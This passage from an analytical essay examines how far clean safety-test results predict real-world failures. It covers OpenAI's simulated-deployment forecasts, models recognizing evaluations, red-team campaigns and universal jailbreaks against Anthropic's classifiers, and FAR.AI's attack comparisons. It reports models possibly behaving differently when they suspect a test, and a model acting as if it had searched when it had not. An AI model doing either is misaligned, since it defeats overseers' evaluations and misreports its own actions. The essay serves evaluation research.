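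Kaur notes that the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. A set of hostile prompts could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still closely resemble attack traffic, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knew of no public one, and thinks that building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

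A month after her paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) supplied part of what she asked for. It released six test sets based on the live traffic of the security company Sangfor, containing 5,231 harmful cases that had got past the company's filter. These are real attacks, but they aren't typical of all attacks because they were selected for getting through. A comparison with attack traffic in general would also need the attempts that the filter stopped.

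### Tests built from real conversations

A company that has records of its users' conversations can test a new model on those instead of writing prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. (The first author is Marcus Williams, not the philosopher.) As with the GPT-5.6 estimates, the new model writes the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, which the team picks at random and strips of identifying details. An automated grader then looks for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the team runs the same grader on real traffic to check its forecasts.

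The study also shows what can happen when a developer relies on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI keeps sets of "challenging prompts", which are real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The results for extremist content were:

| Model | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 2.0 |
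| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Four clean results in a row did not reveal that the failure rate in real use had risen more than fivefold between the last two models. At GPT-5.4's rate, a billion prompts a day would produce about 46,000 failures a day. The clean results are consistent with that rate, since by the rule of three the developer would need about 65,000 clean prompts to rule it out, even if the challenging prompts were at least as likely to cause failures as ordinary ones. But anyone who concluded from the clean results that there would be no failures in ordinary use would have been wrong each time.

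The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulated conversations predicted failure rates no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast concerned a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2.

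Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, such as how the model's tools worked. With a perfect setup, the largest error from using an earlier model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it for models released in 2025 and 2026 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

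These figures roughly indicate how much Indurkhya's worry matters for ordinary use. Old conversations are worse evidence than recent ones, but a sample from one period can still give a useful estimate for the next. That fits Campbell and Franklin's advice to reduce our confidence a little rather than give up. The estimate might not be useful if a new model could do things that earlier users had no reason to ask for.

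Records of past conversations are weaker evidence about hostile use. The team left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, programs that connect to the model directly, and users who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Somebody planning to misuse a model might well prefer one of these. A simulation based on these records is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one.

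### When a model recognizes a test

A test prompt can also differ from a user's prompt in that the model can recognize it as a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own behavior and classify each as a test or a real conversation. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-like questions.

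Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In conventional tests of whether GPT-5.2 behaves as its developers intend, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test between 1.2% and 26.8% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. These figures count only suspicions that appeared in the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Later models' reasoning may therefore be a poorer guide to whether they suspect a test.

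A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model might behave better because it expects somebody to check its work, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

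A clean sample can mislead if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and never fails on those, but fails on the rest as often as it would with users. Only about 150 of the 3,000 test prompts then provide any evidence about ordinary use. Even if those prompts were otherwise like users' prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2%, or 20 million failures a day. If the model recognized every test, the sample would set no upper limit, and nearly every prompt could be clean-until-launch.

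Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests. On three measures of test awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real ones. Hostile requests are much harder to make realistic than ordinary ones, because asking for something that ordinary users seldom want may itself make a red team's prompt look like a test.

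## Whether later attackers resemble the testers

A developer who can't show that its testers' prompts resemble later prompts could sample attackers instead. If the people who attack a model after its release are much like the people who tested it, and every tester failed, then most attackers should fail too, even though nobody can predict what they will type. The unit is then a whole campaign, including any revised prompts, and the population is all the campaigns that people will run against the model.

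### How many clean campaigns a developer needs

Suppose each tester runs one independent campaign, and later attackers come from the same pool as the testers. If 5% of campaigns succeed, the chance that 59 campaigns all fail is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For 58, it is 5.1%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 clean campaigns to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

This is useful if the model has one attacker. If it has 1,000, each with a 5% chance of success, about 50 will succeed. To keep the chance of any success below 5%, the developer needs (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ to be at least 0.95, so no more than about one campaign in 19,500 can succeed. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 clean campaigns, or roughly 58 for each later attacker.

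The number is so large partly because it includes two safety margins, one for the estimate of the success rate and one for the attackers' luck. An argument closer to Williams's own uses only one. It treats the *n* test campaigns and the *N* later ones as a single population in random order. If exactly one campaign succeeds, the probability that it is a later one is *N*/(*n* + *N*). If several succeed, it is even less likely that all of them come later. So the chance that the testers find nothing and an attacker then succeeds is at most *N*/(*n* + *N*). With 1,000 later attackers, this upper limit is 5% after 19,000 test campaigns and 94% after 59. However, it applies to the chance, before any testing, that both events will happen. As Maher argued, the right degree of confidence may differ once we have seen the clean result.

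Both calculations assume independent testers, but testers read the same papers and forums. If 59 testers use only six methods, and each method works either for everyone or for no one, their campaigns provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 5% to 39%. Attackers also copy one another. A thousand people repeating a failed method add little danger, but if a method works, they can all use it.

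### Anthropic's tests, version by version

Anthropic has published several tests of this kind on its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations with a model and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and what is forbidden.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, which offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worked for more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

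If these 183 people were independent draws from the pool of future attackers, the 95% upper limit on an attacker's chance of success would be 1.6%. The researchers' central estimate was that the group spent 4,720 hours, or about 26 per person. At that rate, 58,000 campaigns would take 1.5 million hours.

The sample was clean only under a strict definition of failure. Nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the questions. Another report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers didn't count it because the classifier had worked. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the answers.

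This prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so it was hardly usable as a product. Anthropic then developed an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A clean result for the prototype doesn't automatically apply to the updated version, any more than a clean result for one model applies to the next.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

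One success among 339 is a rate of 0.3%, and counting all four gives 1.2%. Both are below the 1.6% limit from the first test. It would have been right to conclude from that test that few attackers would succeed, but not that none would, since an attacker succeeded within weeks. These results could have occurred even if the two systems were equally hard to break, because if one attacker in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will fail to find one 58% of the time.

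Still, the agreement between the two tests may be partly luck, because so much had changed between them. Anthropic doesn't identify the exact version it used in the challenge, although the focus on chemical weapons matches the updated classifiers. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in ordinary use it could have updated them after spotting an attack. The total number of participants is uncertain too, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may leave out people who never got that far.

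*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four later systems. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak has to get answers to all eight.

| System | Model it guarded | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
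|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first system in the table has the same basic design as the prototype that 183 people had failed to break, but with far fewer refusals. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in it, so the prototype's clean record was a poor guide to later versions of the same design.

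The final system got through 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but its testers sent fewer than a third as many queries as the first system's. At the first system's rate of about one universal jailbreak per 198,000 queries, they would have had a 32% chance of finding none. The drop in high-risk vulnerabilities is better evidence of an improvement. At the first system's rate, we would expect between three and four, and the chance of finding no more than one is about 12%. These figures are too favorable to the new system, because they treat each query as an independent trial. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of testers, so we can't calculate a limit per campaign. Between the second and third tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and increased the top reward to $35,000.

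### What other people found

The two-stage system provides the clearest evidence about whether one group of attackers can represent another. The paid volunteers sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A change of version can't explain the difference. The volunteers' clean result fairly described what people like them could do, but it didn't apply to the experts.

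Other expert groups have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in several versions of the classifiers, both before and after release. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had broken every system they examined, though some had become much slower to break. The institute has since announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has built several versions, so the attack may not work on the final system in the table.

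We might have predicted some of these differences from how Anthropic recruited its first testers. It selected them partly for "demonstrated ethical judgment", which is sensible when the task involves weapons but excludes some of the people the classifiers are supposed to stop. Testers could also collect their reward for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything more powerful. On the other hand, Anthropic gave them help it wouldn't give a criminal, by telling them how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. We can't tell whether this help outweighed the other differences, but anyone who has read the recruitment rules has reason to think the sample is unrepresentative, so Campbell and Franklin's default doesn't apply.

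Later attackers may also want something the testers weren't looking for. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that an external reward program lasting over 1,000 hours found none either. Within days of the release, an outside researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to Kovacs, also in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the examples didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only publicly available information.

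Then researchers at Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards against hacking, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. The company argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only simple software flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). When the model returned about two weeks later, there was still no known universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

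The clean result therefore held, at least for those weeks. But it concerned universal jailbreaks, and the government acted on a narrow one. Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

### Four models under the same attacks

The systems, questions and testers all changed in the tests of Anthropic's classifiers, whereas FAR.AI kept the attacks the same and changed only the model. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

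| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The conditions were nearly identical, though in the first round Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with less reasoning effort than the other two models. Timm and colleagues think that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower effort should have helped the attackers.

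Grok and Gemini act as partial positive controls because their results show that FAR.AI's attacks still worked on some leading models. If FAR.AI had tested only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader might have suspected otherwise. If Fable 5 were as vulnerable as Gemini and the random attacks were independent, the chance that all 1,000 would fail would be about 1 in 77 million.

The controls are partial because they show that these attacks can break a poorly defended model, but not that they would expose a flaw in a well-defended one. A copy of Fable 5 with a known weakness would be a better control. In biology, the random attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in any of the four models, so these results can't show that the random search would detect a weakness there. The expert's attacks do have a control in biology, because they produced ten universal jailbreaks in that area against an older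 model, Grok 4.3.

The random attacks also have much in common, since each uses one of 23 core strategies. In the extreme case where attacks with the same strategy always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 attacks count as only 23, and the upper limit on the success rate for Fable 5 rises from 0.3% to 12%. Timm and colleagues correct their cost estimates for overlap, but they measure it only among successful attacks, so they can't adjust for a long run of similar failures.

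The table also shows how much a success rate depends on the attacker. Random attacks on Gemini succeeded 1.8% of the time, and the upper end of the usual 95% interval is only 2.8%. The expert's attacks succeeded 46% of the time. A prediction of the expert's results based on the random attacks would have been wrong by a factor of about 25, even though the model and the techniques were the same.

The random attacks were a better guide to where a model was weak. Across the five areas for Grok and Gemini, the expert tended to succeed most where random attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). Unskilled testers may therefore show which safeguards need the most work, even if they can't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since the expert chose from the same techniques.

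Attackers with other techniques might do better against the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back and did not test adaptive ones. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who had inside knowledge of the defenses, found universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, though perhaps in earlier versions than the one FAR.AI tested.

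### How a developer could test the assumption

A developer could find out how closely later attackers resemble its testers by making the comparison part of the test. It would first define a pool, such as everyone who applies to a reward program and meets published conditions, and then choose testers from it by lottery instead of picking the most promising applicants. This gives Ambrose the fair draw she demanded, at least for conclusions about that pool.

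Suppose the lottery selects 600 people and assigns half of them to a second group, which gets access only after the release. Both groups attack the same frozen copy of the system, answer the same questions and compete for the same rewards. If the first 300 find nothing, the developer publishes a prediction before the second 300 begin. The prediction should state the version, the scoring rule and the number of successful attacks that would count against it.

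The lottery makes that number easy to choose. If neither the release nor the passage of time matters, each person who can break the system is equally likely to be in either group. The chance that five such people are all in the second group is about 1 in 32, or 3%. After a clean first round, five or more successes in the second would be good evidence that attackers had learned something in the meantime. The second group should be allowed to use anything published since the release, because real attackers will use it.

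The developer should register separate predictions for people outside the pool, including government experts and private teams with their own tools. It can also search its usage records for successful attacks. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, though a search of such records will miss any attack that nobody recognizes. If the prediction held for the second group but failed for the outside experts, as it would have for the two-stage system, the developer would know it had recruited from the wrong pool. If it failed for the second group as well, the clean result was out of date.
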